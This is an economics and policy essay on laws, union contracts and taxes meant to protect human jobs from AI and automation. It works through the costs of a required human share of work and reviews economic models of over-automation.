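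Oregon's nursing law protects even less. Since January 2026, it has barred any "nonhuman entity" from calling itself a registered nurse, a nurse practitioner or any of several related titles. The bill followed a technology company's announcement of an AI program that would do nursing work for $9 an hour, about a tenth of a nurse's pay, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2025) gives a narrower official concern, the "risk of patient confusion," and records no fiscal impact. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) overstates the law by listing Oregon among the states that restricted the use of AI to replace people. The law restricts only titles, so a hospital may still give the program any amount of nursing work under another name.

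A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3702, would bar AI from specific tasks, including nursing assessments, care plans, triage and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. It would not set the number of nurses a hospital employs, as nurse-to-patient ratios in some states do.

### Call centres

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*. Companies must also disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. Fines can reach $5,000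 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can seek them.

The bill became weaker at each stage. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, announced a five-minute limit and a cap on how long an agent could then leave the customer on hold. The summer version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee allowed 15 minutes, or an appointment within an hour. The signed version gives companies until the next business day, so a customer locked out of an account on a Friday afternoon could wait until Monday.

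Zbur presents the law as consumer protection and told a reporter that it was probably his most popular bill of the session, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents many call-centre workers, says in *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California* that the law will also help protect their jobs. Business groups led by the state's chamber of commerce objected in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that the law would raise operating costs and prices and might make service worse.

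The number of jobs the law protects depends on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a company gets 10,000 enquiries a day and one customer in ten asks for a person. If each conversation lasts eight minutes, the company needs about 133 hours of agents' time a day, or roughly 20 full-time workers. If the software improves and only one customer in fifty asks, it needs four. The rule is a sensible test of the claim that people value human service, because it requires human work only where somebody wants it, but the union cannot count on the jobs. Companies could discourage requests by making them tedious, and a prosecutor would have to show that they had not acted in good faith.

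The law does not require customer service agents to work in a particular place. An April version of it, the California Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), defined such an agent as a natural person who is an employee, contractor or representative of the business. Under that definition, a contractor's agent in Manila would qualify.

The federal Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell callers where the agent is and whether they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Companies would also have to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before moving a call centre abroad, and those that moved would lose access to new federal grants and loans. The bill would discourage offshoring directly but AI only indirectly, since a company that replaced its American agents with software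 would need only enough people to take the transferred calls.

### Shops

Supermarkets have been replacing cashiers with self-checkout machines for two decades, without any AI, and the rules proposed for these machines are minimum staffing rules. The California Federation of Labor Unions has pushed for limits on self-checkout to protect cashiers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Government, and a statewide bill failed in 2024. In 2025, Long Beach passed an ordinance that requires food and drug stores to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines in use and limits self-checkout customers to 15 items. The city called the measure "Safe Stores are Staffed Stores" and justified it mainly as a way to reduce theft and keep staff safe.

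A store's savings from self-checkout depend heavily on the required ratio of attendants to machines. If a customer takes twice as long at a machine as with a cashier, three machines do the work of one and a half cashiers. With one attendant for every three machines, the store saves half a cashier's wage, which must cover the machines and any extra theft. With one attendant for every six machines, which replace three cashiers, it saves two wages. Some Long Beach supermarkets closed their self-checkout lanes after the ordinance took effect, as this arithmetic would lead us to expect. That may be a success for the union if the stores opened enough staffed lanes to replace them, but otherwise customers wait longer in line.

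### A required percentage of human work

None of these laws sets a minimum percentage of human work, and no government appears to have enacted such a minimum for AI. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) sorts the American bills that require a human role into four kinds, none of which involves a percentage. The bills require a person to review the software's output, let workers override it, give more weight to the worker's own evaluation, or reserve particular tasks for people.

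The consultancy Gartner forecasts that at least three in ten "top economies" will have "certified human quotas" by 2032, according to HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*. If "top economies" means the twenty largest, six countries would have to adopt quotas in six years, and none has them now. The article doesn't name likely countries or explain how Gartner reached the figure, and Gartner sells advice to the employers who would have to comply. The article's precedents are also weak. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an Australian court ruling concerned the redeployment of staff before a restructuring, but neither sets a required amount of human work. The article describes the quotas as keeping people "meaningfully involved". If a human-oversight rule is enough for that, the forecast may well come true without any government setting a percentage.

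A law that sets a human quota would have to specify what the quota is a percentage of. Headcount would not work, because it doesn't include software, so every company's staff is already 100 percent human. A legislature could instead require companies to keep, say, 80 percent of the staff they had in 2025. That would limit layoffs, and the limit would apply equally to companies that were losing customers and companies that were buying AI.

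As with the bank's helpline, the other measures can give very different answers for the same company. A hypothetical insurer settles 100,000 claims a year. Software settles 90,000 simple ones, at five seconds and 20 cents each, while staff settle 10,000 difficult ones, which take an hour each and cost $40 in wages. People do 10 percent of the work if the law counts claims, 99 percent if it counts hours, since the software runs for only 125 hours, and 96 percent if it counts spending. The insurer would fall far short of a 50 percent floor based on claims but easily meet one based on hours or spending. A floor based on hours or spending also becomes easier to meet as the software gets faster or cheaper, which is when its supporters would want it to constrain companies.

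Counting tasks avoids that problem but requires an official list of tasks. Settling a claim could count as one task or a dozen, including reading the form, checking the policy and writing the letter. Each company would prefer the list that credited people with the most tasks, and the regulator would have to update it as jobs changed.

The insurer could also comply only on paper. If a claim counts as human work whenever a person approves it, a clerk who spends ten seconds on each claim could approve all 90,000 of the software's claims in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Something similar can already happen under disclosure rules. Khan notes that some bills excuse a business from revealing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause." The clerk might also get the blame when the software is wrong, a position that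 the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Since 2011, Saudi Arabia has required private companies to employ a minimum share of Saudi citizens. To meet the quota, some put citizens on the payroll who did no work, and the government later ruled that citizens paid below a certain wage would not count in full. A quota for human work would need similar safeguards. Krasniewska, a Gartner executive, expects employers to have to "prove they're doing it" with audit trails.

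A quota must also specify who has to meet the percentage. If every company must, a new firm with ten employees and a lot of software would have to hire people it doesn't need, while an older firm might already comply. A company could also buy finished work from a supplier that uses AI, so that the AI's share would count toward the supplier's total instead of its own. A minimum for a whole sector avoids some of these problems but makes no particular company responsible for meeting it. Many American states solve the same problem for electricity by requiring each utility to get a certain share of its power from renewable sources and letting it buy certificates from others who produce more. A market in certificates for human work would keep jobs where they cost least, but human work has no unit comparable to the kilowatt-hour.

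Lawmakers have to decide whether contractors and foreign staff count toward a human quota, which depends on whose jobs the law is meant to protect. If they count, companies will meet the minimum with the cheapest workers available anywhere, and the law may end up protecting jobs in another country. If foreign staff do not count, the quota also becomes a trade barrier, and a company whose call centre has always been in India would fail it without having automated anything.

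The enacted laws avoid most of these problems because they require a person for something an inspector can count, such as a college course, a therapy session or a group of three checkouts. This makes them easier to enforce than a percentage quota would be. It also means they protect few jobs, because employers can often make the course larger or the session shorter.

### What dockworkers won by contract

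Some American unions have won stricter limits through bargaining than legislatures have been willing to pass. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract raises wages by 62 percent, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add semi-automated cranes only if they also add workers, reportedly at least one for each crane. The union openly said these limits were meant to protect jobs.

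The contract has stronger enforcement than any of the statutes. A port operator that broke it would face arbitration and perhaps eventually another strike, which would cost far more than a $10,000 fine. The contract also expires in September 2030, so the two sides will have to renegotiate the limits with six more years of evidence about the machines. Most of the statutes have no expiration date. The disadvantage is that importers and their customers pay part of the cost but take no part in the bargaining.

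The West Coast dockworkers' union agreed in 2008 that employers could automate terminals, and employers have since automated several at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The California legislature later passed a bill to discourage automation of port jobs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to Bloomberg Government.

Hollywood's screenwriters won a minimum staffing rule in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Studios must hire at least three writers for a television season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve and six for anything longer, unless one person writes the whole season. Under the same contract, text produced by AI does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot reduce a writer's credit or fee by supplying an AI-generated first draft. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

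Khan suggests that legislators use union contracts as templates, because the contracts reflect how people work with the machines in practice. But a law that copies the terms does not give workers the bargaining power that won them. Dockworkers can close a port, and ships have few other places to unload. A therapist in private practice has no employer to strike against, and a company can move call-centre work abroad within months, so these workers have more reason than dockworkers to ask for a law.

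## What a required human share costs: the arithmetic

No government has set a minimum percentage of work that humans must do alongside AI, but that kind of rule is the easiest to price. It also covers a ban on AI, which is a minimum of 100 percent.

Suppose a person does one unit of some job for w dollars and AI does the same unit, equally well, for r dollars, where r is less than w. The law requires people to do at least a share s of the units. A firm that does exactly what the law requires then pays, on average, for each unit:

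s × w + (1 − s) × r

The same sum equals r + s × (w − r), the cost of doing everything with AI plus a surcharge. If firms compete, customers pay this price.

The formula assumes that firms stop at the legal minimum. This follows in such a simple model because every unit that a firm moves from a person to AI saves the same amount, w − r. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, prove the same result for a firm with several layers of managers, where the cost of each worker or system includes a charge for the risk of mistakes. If every available person costs more than some available AI system after that charge, the cheapest arrangement gives people exactly the required share. A minimum below the share that firms would choose anyway has no effect, so it adds no cost.

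### A tax and a subsidy that nobody votes on

Under the floor, the price of a unit is higher than the cost of AI by s × (w − r) and lower than the cost of a person by (1 − s) × (w − r). The effect on firms and customers is the same as if the government taxed each unit of AI work by the first amount and subsidized each unit of human work by the second. The tax raises exactly what the subsidy costs, so no money passes through the treasury, and the legislature never has to vote on an amount.

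Economists have found this result in other industries. Fischer (2009), in *Renewable Portfolio Standards*, shows that requiring a share of electricity to come from renewable sources subsidises wind and solar producers through the certificates they sell, and taxes the other producers, who have to buy them. *The theory of domestic content protection and content preference* (1981) shows something similar for laws that require manufacturers to use a share of domestic parts, which are equivalent to a combination of more familiar trade policies. Fischer also found that a modest renewable requirement can lower the price of electricity when the price of power from other sources falls steeply as their producers sell less, while renewable power gets only a little more expensive as its producers sell more. A required human share in one industry is unlikely to make AI cheaper in this way, because a single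 industry buys too little computing power to move its price.

### A worked example

Imagine a town whose businesses spend $1,000,000 a year on bookkeeping, whatever the price. A unit is the work a bookkeeper does in an hour, and it costs $40 from a person or $10 from software. Without a required human share, software does all the work and the businesses get 100,000 units.

A 30 percent floor raises the price to 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10, or $19 per unit. The budget now buys 52,632 units, and people do 15,789 of them, enough for about eight full-time jobs. The hidden tax is $9 on each unit that software does, and the hidden subsidy is $21 on each unit that a person does. The tax and the subsidy each total about $331,600.

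Customers pay $9 more for each of the 52,632 units they still buy, which costs them $473,700. They also go without 47,368 units that were worth between $10 and $19 each to them. The value of those units above their $10 price adds $168,200, for a total loss of $641,900. With a fixed budget, the total loss equals the budget times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old one, here 1,000,000 × ln(1.9).

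| | Free use of AI | 30 percent floor | Ban on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $10 | $19 | $40 |
| Units bought | 100,000 | 52,632 | 25,000 |
| Units done by people | 0 | 15,789 | 25,000 |
| Pay to bookkeepers | $0 | $631,600 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss to customers | $0 | $641,900 | $1,386,300 |
| Loss to customers per full-time job | none kept | $81,300 | $110,900 |

The ban costs customers more than twice as much as the floor but provides only 58 percent more human work. Each of the 9,211 extra units costs customers about $81, twice what the bookkeeper is paid to do it. The loss from the ban is larger than the whole budget, which is possible because cheap bookkeeping was worth far more to the town than it paid.

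In the table, the required human share is a share of units of work. If the law instead required 30 percent of spending to go to people, bookkeepers would get $300,000 for 7,500 units, the price would be $12.90, and customers would lose about $254,900.

### What the bookkeepers would otherwise do

Most of what customers lose goes to bookkeepers as pay, so the loss to the country depends on what the bookkeepers would otherwise do, as it did for the toll collectors. If they could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, they gain nothing from the floor, and the country loses the full $641,900. If they would otherwise do nothing of any value, they gain $631,600 and the country loses only $10,300.

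| Value of an hour of the bookkeeper's time elsewhere | Workers gain from floor | Country loses from floor | Workers gain from ban | Country loses from ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | $641,900 | $0 | $1,386,300 |
| $24 | $252,600 | $389,200 | $400,000 | $986,300 |
| $0 | $631,600 | $10,300 | $1,000,000 | $386,300 |

The loss in the bottom row is small because the floor also saves money on software. The 15,789 units that people do would have cost $157,900 to do by machine, and this saving nearly offsets the $168,200 that customers lose on the units they no longer buy. A floor of 10 percent would leave the country better off, since customers would lose $262,400 and bookkeepers would gain $307,700. When people have nothing else to do, their time costs the country nothing, although the firm still has to pay $40 for it. The gain disappears at a floor of about 28 percent, and a ban is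 a clear loss even when people have nothing else to do.

The bottom row is an extreme case, because time away from work is usually worth something. In *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-work Time*, Mas and Pallais (2019) offered job applicants random combinations of wages and hours and inferred from their choices how much they valued their time. For unemployed applicants, the leisure and housework they would give up for a full-time job were worth 60 percent of what the job would produce after tax, or 72 percent counting childcare and the fixed costs of working. The $24 in the middle row is 60 percent of $40, ignoring taxes. The figure is probably lower for people who have been out of work for years, since long unemployment damages skills and health.

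The top row is also too extreme. Among people who lost a job they had held for at least three years, 17.0 percent of men and 14.3 percent of women had left the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). Suppose two-thirds of the bookkeepers find work at $36 an hour and the others' time is worth $24 an hour. An hour of a bookkeeper's time is then worth $32 on average, so bookkeepers gain $126,300 from the floor and the country loses $515,500. Customers lose about $5 for each $1 that bookkeepers gain.

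People displaced by AI may do worse than this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a job, often in another occupation exposed to AI. Five weeks' pay is about a tenth of a year's earnings, a serious loss for a household but far from the bottom row. The outside option would get much worse if AI spread faster than workers could retrain. In the model in *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), faster adoption raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

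### A floor, a cheque or a wage subsidy

The workers' gain in the second table is also the payment that would leave them as well off without the floor as with it. The country's loss is what customers would save by making that payment instead. For example, if the bookkeepers' time is worth $24 an hour elsewhere, customers could pay them $252,600 and still be $389,200 better off than under the floor.

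This assumes that raising taxes causes no economic loss. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and 1992 US federal guidance put that loss at 25 cents for each dollar raised. At that rate, the cheque is still cheaper than the floor only if an hour of the bookkeeper's time is worth more than about $7.50 elsewhere.

A wage subsidy of $30 an hour does better than the floor in either case. Firms would be willing to employ people for the same 15,789 hours, the price would stay at $10, and the town would still get all 100,000 units. The subsidy would cost $473,700, or $592,100 including the waste from taxation, compared with $641,900 for the floor. The choice between a subsidy and a cheque depends on whether the bookkeeper's time is worth more elsewhere than the $10 an hour the software costs. If it is, the country should let the software do the work and send the cheque.

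A subsidy is better than a required share if the purpose is to keep a certain number of people employed, but not if the purpose is to reach a given ratio of human to software work. In *The Economics of Content Protection*, Mussa (1984) asked for the cheapest way to reach a given ratio of domestic to foreign parts in products such as cars, and concluded that requiring a share of domestic parts is better than either taxing foreign parts or subsidizing domestic ones. To get a 30 percent ratio in the town with a subsidy, the government would have to subsidize 30,000 human units, because customers buy so many more units at $10, and the cost would be $900,000. A tax on software high enough to make people competitive would raise the price to $40.

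Who pays also matters. A tax on automation and a subsidy for human work both change a firm's decision about the next task to automate, according to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), but who ends up better or worse off depends on where the money comes from and where it goes. Under the floor, the customers of one industry pay. It is hard to see why only businesses that need bookkeeping should support displaced bookkeepers.

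The best practical argument for the floor is that the state does not have to decide who lost a job because of AI. Employers' statements about this are unreliable, as the gap between layoff announcements and New York's forms showed. If twice as many people claim cheques as AI displaced, the total bill doubles. The floor avoids this problem but has a similar one, since it pays whoever holds the job, including people who could earn as much elsewhere. The floor also needs no annual vote, whereas a legislature can stop the cheques in any budget. Supporters of direct help want governments to begin before they know how large the displacement will be, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls uncertainty about its pace "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

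### Quality and the true price of AI

The example assumes that software and people do equally good work. Where AI alone cannot reach the quality a job requires, firms keep people to do the rest without any law, as in the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026). The floor then costs less than the formula suggests, because firms would employ some of the required people anyway. If the software is better than the bookkeepers, the floor costs more, because customers also get more mistakes.

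The price of the software may also leave out some of its cost. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that employers are asking back nearly 20 percent of the American workers they replaced with AI, which suggests many employers misjudged the saving. If correcting errors added $15 to the cost of each unit that software did, each of those units would cost $25, and the 30 percent floor would cost customers only $165,500.

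AI also costs more for some tasks than others. Suppose it does 70 percent of the bookkeeping for $10 a unit but needs $25 a unit for the other 30 percent, such as sorting out a shoebox of receipts. Firms would assign their required human workers to those harder tasks. The price would still be $19 with the floor, but it would have been $14.50 without it, so customers would lose about $270,300 instead of $641,900. Mussa assumes the same pattern for domestic parts, so the first few percentage points of a requirement cost the least.

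### Cheaper AI every year

The prices that companies charge for running AI models have fallen quickly, though unevenly across tasks, as Banerjee and colleagues note. Suppose the software's price halves to $5. With the floor, the cost of bookkeeping falls only from $19 to $15.50, and it can never fall below $12, because people must do 30 percent of the work at $40. Customers' loss, compared with unrestricted use of the software, grows from $641,900 to $1,131,400. Even if the bookkeepers have nothing else to do, the country's loss rises from $10,300 to $357,200 without any change in the law.

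Some of that increase comes from assuming a fixed budget, with which the town would buy 200,000 units at $5. If the town needed exactly 100,000 units whatever the price, the loss to customers would rise only from $900,000 to $1,050,000.

A required human share can also slow improvements in human work. Mussa shows that a required share reduces what a firm gains from finding ways to use less of the protected input, and increases what it gains from finding ways to use less of the other one. This would apply to bookkeepers if the law measured their share by hours or spending. A tool that let them work twice as fast would push the firm below the required share. The firm would then have to give them more work to comply, so it would gain less from buying the tool.

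### Competition from outside and power inside

A higher floor can reduce human work, because it raises the price and customers buy less. Mussa worked out when this drop in sales outweighs the larger human share. In the bookkeeping example, raising the floor above 30 percent adds human work only if a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by less than about 2.1 percent. If it cut sales by 3 percent instead, human work would peak at 4,938 units with a floor of one-sixth, compared with 4,374 units at a 30 percent floor and 1,563 under a ban on AI.

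Customers are most likely to leave when they can buy from somewhere without the rule. If a firm in the next state sells bookkeeping by software for $10 and the law cannot reach it, the town's businesses will go there and the rule will protect hardly any jobs. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, found a similar limit for cars. Since 2020, a car has needed 75 percent North American content to cross the region's borders free of tariffs. They fitted a model to data on the parts in cars sold there and found that stricter requirements increase regional sourcing up to a point, then reduce it, because firms can pay the tariff instead of complying. In the model, the 75 percent rule cuts car employment in all three countries if assembly plants stay where they are. If plants can move, jobs shift to the United States, but total employment in the region falls by half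 a percent.

A floor also gives the workers it protects more bargaining power. Bookkeepers who ask for more than $10 a unit would get no work without the floor, but with it, a union or licensing board could push their pay to $60. The price would rise to $25 and human work would fall from 15,789 units to 12,000, but bookkeepers' total pay would rise from $631,600 to $720,000. Mussa finds that a sole supplier of the protected input always gains when a requirement begins to bind.

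The bookkeeping example assumes a fixed budget, so it also leaves out that displaced workers spend less. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), this reduces other firms' sales, which is a reason to tax automation.

### The worth of having a job

The tables include only the pay from a job. If bookkeepers also value the routine, the company or the sense of being useful, the floor gives them more than the tables show. How much these benefits must be worth to justify the floor depends heavily on what else the bookkeepers could do with their time. If they have nothing else to do, the floor breaks even when the benefits are worth 65 cents an hour to them. If their time is worth $24 an hour elsewhere, the benefits would have to be worth nearly $25 an hour, more than half their pay. A subsidised job would offer the same routine and company while leaving the price of bookkeeping at $10, so these benefits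 are a better argument against the cheque than for the floor.

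## Economic models in which slowing automation helps

The bookkeeping example assumed that firms switch to software at the right time, and covered only who gains and who loses when a law stops them. Some economists have built models in which firms automate too early or too much, so slowing them down could leave people better off overall. Most of these models deal with a *second best*, where the ideal remedy is unavailable and a cruder one may help. A government that could identify everyone who lost income to AI and fully repay them would usually have no reason to slow automation. No government can do that, so economists use these models to study what it should do instead.

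### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) assumes that displaced workers face two difficulties. Changing occupation takes time, often with a spell of unemployment or retraining, and it permanently lowers a worker's productivity, by 18 percent in the paper's calculations, because some skills do not transfer. Displaced workers also cannot borrow. Their income drops when firms automate their occupation and partly recovers over the following years, so they have to cut their spending most in the years when their income is lowest.

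Firms overlook this because they discount the future at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who have savings. Suppose that postponing a machine would raise a worker's pay by $1,000 this year and cut it by $1,200 in five years. At 2 percent interest, the later cut is worth $1,087 today, so the delay looks like a net loss. But a worker who can't get a loan and would willingly borrow at 20 percent values the cut at only $482 and would choose the delay.

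The argument depends on workers being both slow to change occupation and limited in how much they can borrow. If they could change occupation at once, their loss of pay would be permanent, which borrowing does not help with, and if they could borrow freely, they would spread a temporary loss over a lifetime. A good public loan scheme for displaced workers would therefore weaken the case for slowing automation, though somebody would have to cover the loans that were not repaid.

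Beraja and Zorzi prove that when both difficulties are severe enough, a government can help displaced workers without hurting anyone else by taxing automation and discouraging some workers from moving into other occupations. Discouraging these moves holds up wages in those occupations, which compensates the people already in them. The tax alone leaves some people worse off, but it is still beneficial on balance, even for a government that attaches no value to equality.

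To find the size of the tax, they fitted a fuller model to the American economy since 1980, when routine occupations employed 56 percent of workers. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years with the best tax. The best tax on firms' investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, peaks at 6.5 to 7 percent after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax is no longer needed by then because most of the workers who are going to move have moved, so their income is steady and they have no reason to borrow.

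The gains are modest. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more spending in every year of their lives, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Workers in other occupations lose 0.19 percent (about $95) and later generations lose 0.08 percent (about $40). The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper put it at 4 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on how they build the model, though changing one assumption at a time in the published version gives estimates of only 0.19 to 0.29 percent.

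AI could make these gains larger if wages in the automated occupations fall behind faster than they did after 1980, as many people expect. But the gains could be smaller if the displaced workers have savings or can borrow easily. Beraja and Zorzi point out that automated checkouts and self-driving vehicles tend to displace people on low or middling pay who have few savings, whereas AI that handles language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. By that reasoning, truck drivers and cashiers have a stronger claim to a slowdown than lawyers or college teachers, but legislative results in California have mostly favored the better-paid workers.

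They also estimated that, to help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to top up each one's wages by about $19,000 in today's value, or $1.1 trillion in total. The federal programme for workers displaced by trade would cost about $28 billion on the same basis at its 2022 budget. Most of the $1.1 trillion would move from taxpayers to displaced workers, so the country would lose only the economic activity that the extra taxes discourage. At the 25 cents per dollar in the federal guidance used for the bookkeepers, that loss is about $275 billion, which should be compared with the output that slower automation gives up.

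Severance pay, which they mention as an alternative to the tax, may suit the problem better. It gives workers cash when they are short of it, and firms that must pay it will consider that cost before they automate. Minnesota's proposal to make employers pay workers for 90 days before deploying the technology is a small version of the same idea.

### A tax on robots when income tax falls short

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) looks at inequality and leaves out borrowing and slow moves between jobs. The government in its model can tax income but cannot vary the tax by occupation, so it cannot direct payments to welders alone. Income tax narrows income gaps but also discourages work. If robots widen pay gaps, a tax on robots narrows them before income tax applies, so the government can reach the same distribution while discouraging work slightly less.

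A small tax of this kind costs very little, because the first robots it keeps out of the factory were barely worth buying. The waste grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 4 percent tax wastes about four times as much as a 2 percent tax. Whenever robots widen pay gaps, then, some tax is better than none. To find the best rate, they add up the following product over all workers, from the lowest paid to the highest:

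marginal income tax rate × earnings ÷ total spending on robots × responsiveness of work to pay × effect of more robots on the pay gap at that point

An attraction of the formula is that nobody has to decide how much equality is worth.

Using evidence on industrial robots in the United States, Costinot and Werning arrived at a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reported in *Should we tax robots?*. Their April 2022 draft gives 3.78 to 6.42 percent instead, so the estimate is uncertain, but both ranges are in single digits. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

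The best tax rate may also fall as automation spreads. In a worked example where cheaper machines always increase inequality, Costinot and Werning show that the tax should fall as machines improve. Each additional machine then adds less to the pay gap, and firms' purchases become more sensitive to price, so the same tax does more damage. This result comes from one simplified economy, and the published paper's abstract says only that the tax "may decrease".

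A legislature might be unwilling to change income tax. In a simulation with a fixed, flat 27 percent income tax, a government that cares only about the poorest people would tax machines at about 126 percent, while one that weighs everybody's dollars equally would subsidise them by about 11 percent. But the benefit of the steep machine tax is tiny compared with what the same government could achieve by reforming income tax, so it is a poor substitute.

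The estimates come from factory robots between 1990 and 2007, and AI may affect pay differently. If it mostly lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers, it narrows pay gaps, and the same formula gives a subsidy instead of a tax. The theory also gives little support for bans. Costinot and Werning's 2018 working paper showed that technological progress always benefits society overall, even when the government can use only a limited set of taxes. That result depends on the government setting those taxes well, and people who lose from automation have some reason to doubt that it will.

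### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

In both of these models, the harm falls on workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, which Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas published in March 2026, firms also harm each other. Workers are customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces the sales of every firm that sold to them. The firm that made the layoffs keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

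Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs and benefits replace 30 percent of what displaced workers lose. Automating the task saves the firm $70. Workers lose $70 that nothing replaces, so they spend $35 less on the industry's products. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of its own sales. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so the firm eventually stops, but by then it has automated 1.9 times as much as would be best for the ten firms together. With a very large number of firms, the figure is 2. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would not have it. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do.

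The remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose because of it. In this example the tax is $31.50 a task, which would more than double the cost of AI. Taxes on profits, a basic income, employee share ownership, retraining and bargaining between firms all fail to close the gap fully. A profit tax, for example, takes the same fraction of profits whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same.

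The claim that only a tax works is too strong, however. In the model, the lost sales per task are:

share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of lost pay that nothing replaces × wage

If unemployment benefits and new jobs replaced all the lost pay, the right tax on automation would be zero. Generous benefits for displaced workers would have this effect, but a basic income would not, because people get it whether or not they lose their jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas make a similar suggestion, which is to spend the tax revenue on retraining so that the tax shrinks as more workers find new jobs.

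The first term, the share of their income that workers spend in their own industry, matters just as much. Truck drivers, for example, spend far less than half their income on trucking. If the share is 2 percent, a layoff costs the industry $1.40 in sales, and firms automate only 2 percent too much. The argument applies to AI that spreads through the whole economy but gives almost no support to a rule for one industry.

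Even for the whole economy, the basic version of the model leaves out important offsets. In it, owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's goods, though the paper reports that some over-automation remains when they do. Output is fixed, so lower spending reduces the price of the same goods, but the model measures welfare as profits plus wages in dollars and ignores buyers' gain from the lower price. A central bank could also cut interest rates if spending fell. The model's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Employers have so far blamed AI for cuts to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, so the effect on total spending today must be very small.

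### Holding automation back to keep wages growing

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider a more extreme future, in which machines eventually learn to do everything people do. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they need. As computers improve, machines take over one task after another, starting with those that need the least. Producing anything requires all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

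Wages depend on a race between automation and investment in machines. When machines take over a task, the people who did it crowd into the remaining human tasks, which lowers pay. But savings fund more machines, and as machines produce more, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which raises pay. In the scenario where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. With the paper's parameter values, they end at roughly a third of their starting level. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year.

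They then ask how fast a government should allow automation if it wants wages to grow as fast as possible. The answer, their Proposition 12, is:

λg = (1 − σ) × (A − ρ − δ) / η

On the left, λg is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. On the right, A is the yearly output of one unit of capital when machines do all the work, ρ is how impatient savers are, δ is how quickly machines wear out, and η is how much people dislike uneven spending over time. These combine into (A − ρ − δ) / η, the rate at which a fully automated economy would grow. The symbol σ measures how easily one task can replace another. The equation means that automation should run at a fixed fraction of the fully automated economy's growth rate, and that the fraction is smaller when tasks replace each other easily. Wages then grow as fast as the fully automated economy would.

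The paper's values are A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1, η = 2 and σ = 0.5. The automated economy grows at 0.36 / 2, or 18 percent a year, so the best rate of automation is half that, 9 percent. The formulas for faster and slower automation give the rest of this table.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
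| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | none |

No economy has ever grown at 18 percent a year for long, so the exact numbers mean little. But the first row is Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case, which resembles the past century. The government that wants the fastest wage growth allows automation nine times faster than in that case. It slows automation only when machines would otherwise take over tasks even faster, which happens after year 14 in the 20-year scenario.

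Slowing automation reduces output only a little at first, but the gap between actual and potential output widens every year until the economy forgoes almost all of its potential. If the restricted economy produced 5 percent of its potential, a 5 percent tax on the output of the unrestricted economy would give workers as much as the restricted economy's entire output. Slowing automation is better for workers only if they cannot get even that small share through taxes, benefits or owning some of the machines. People who expect a few owners to control both the machines and the government may well believe that workers could not get it.

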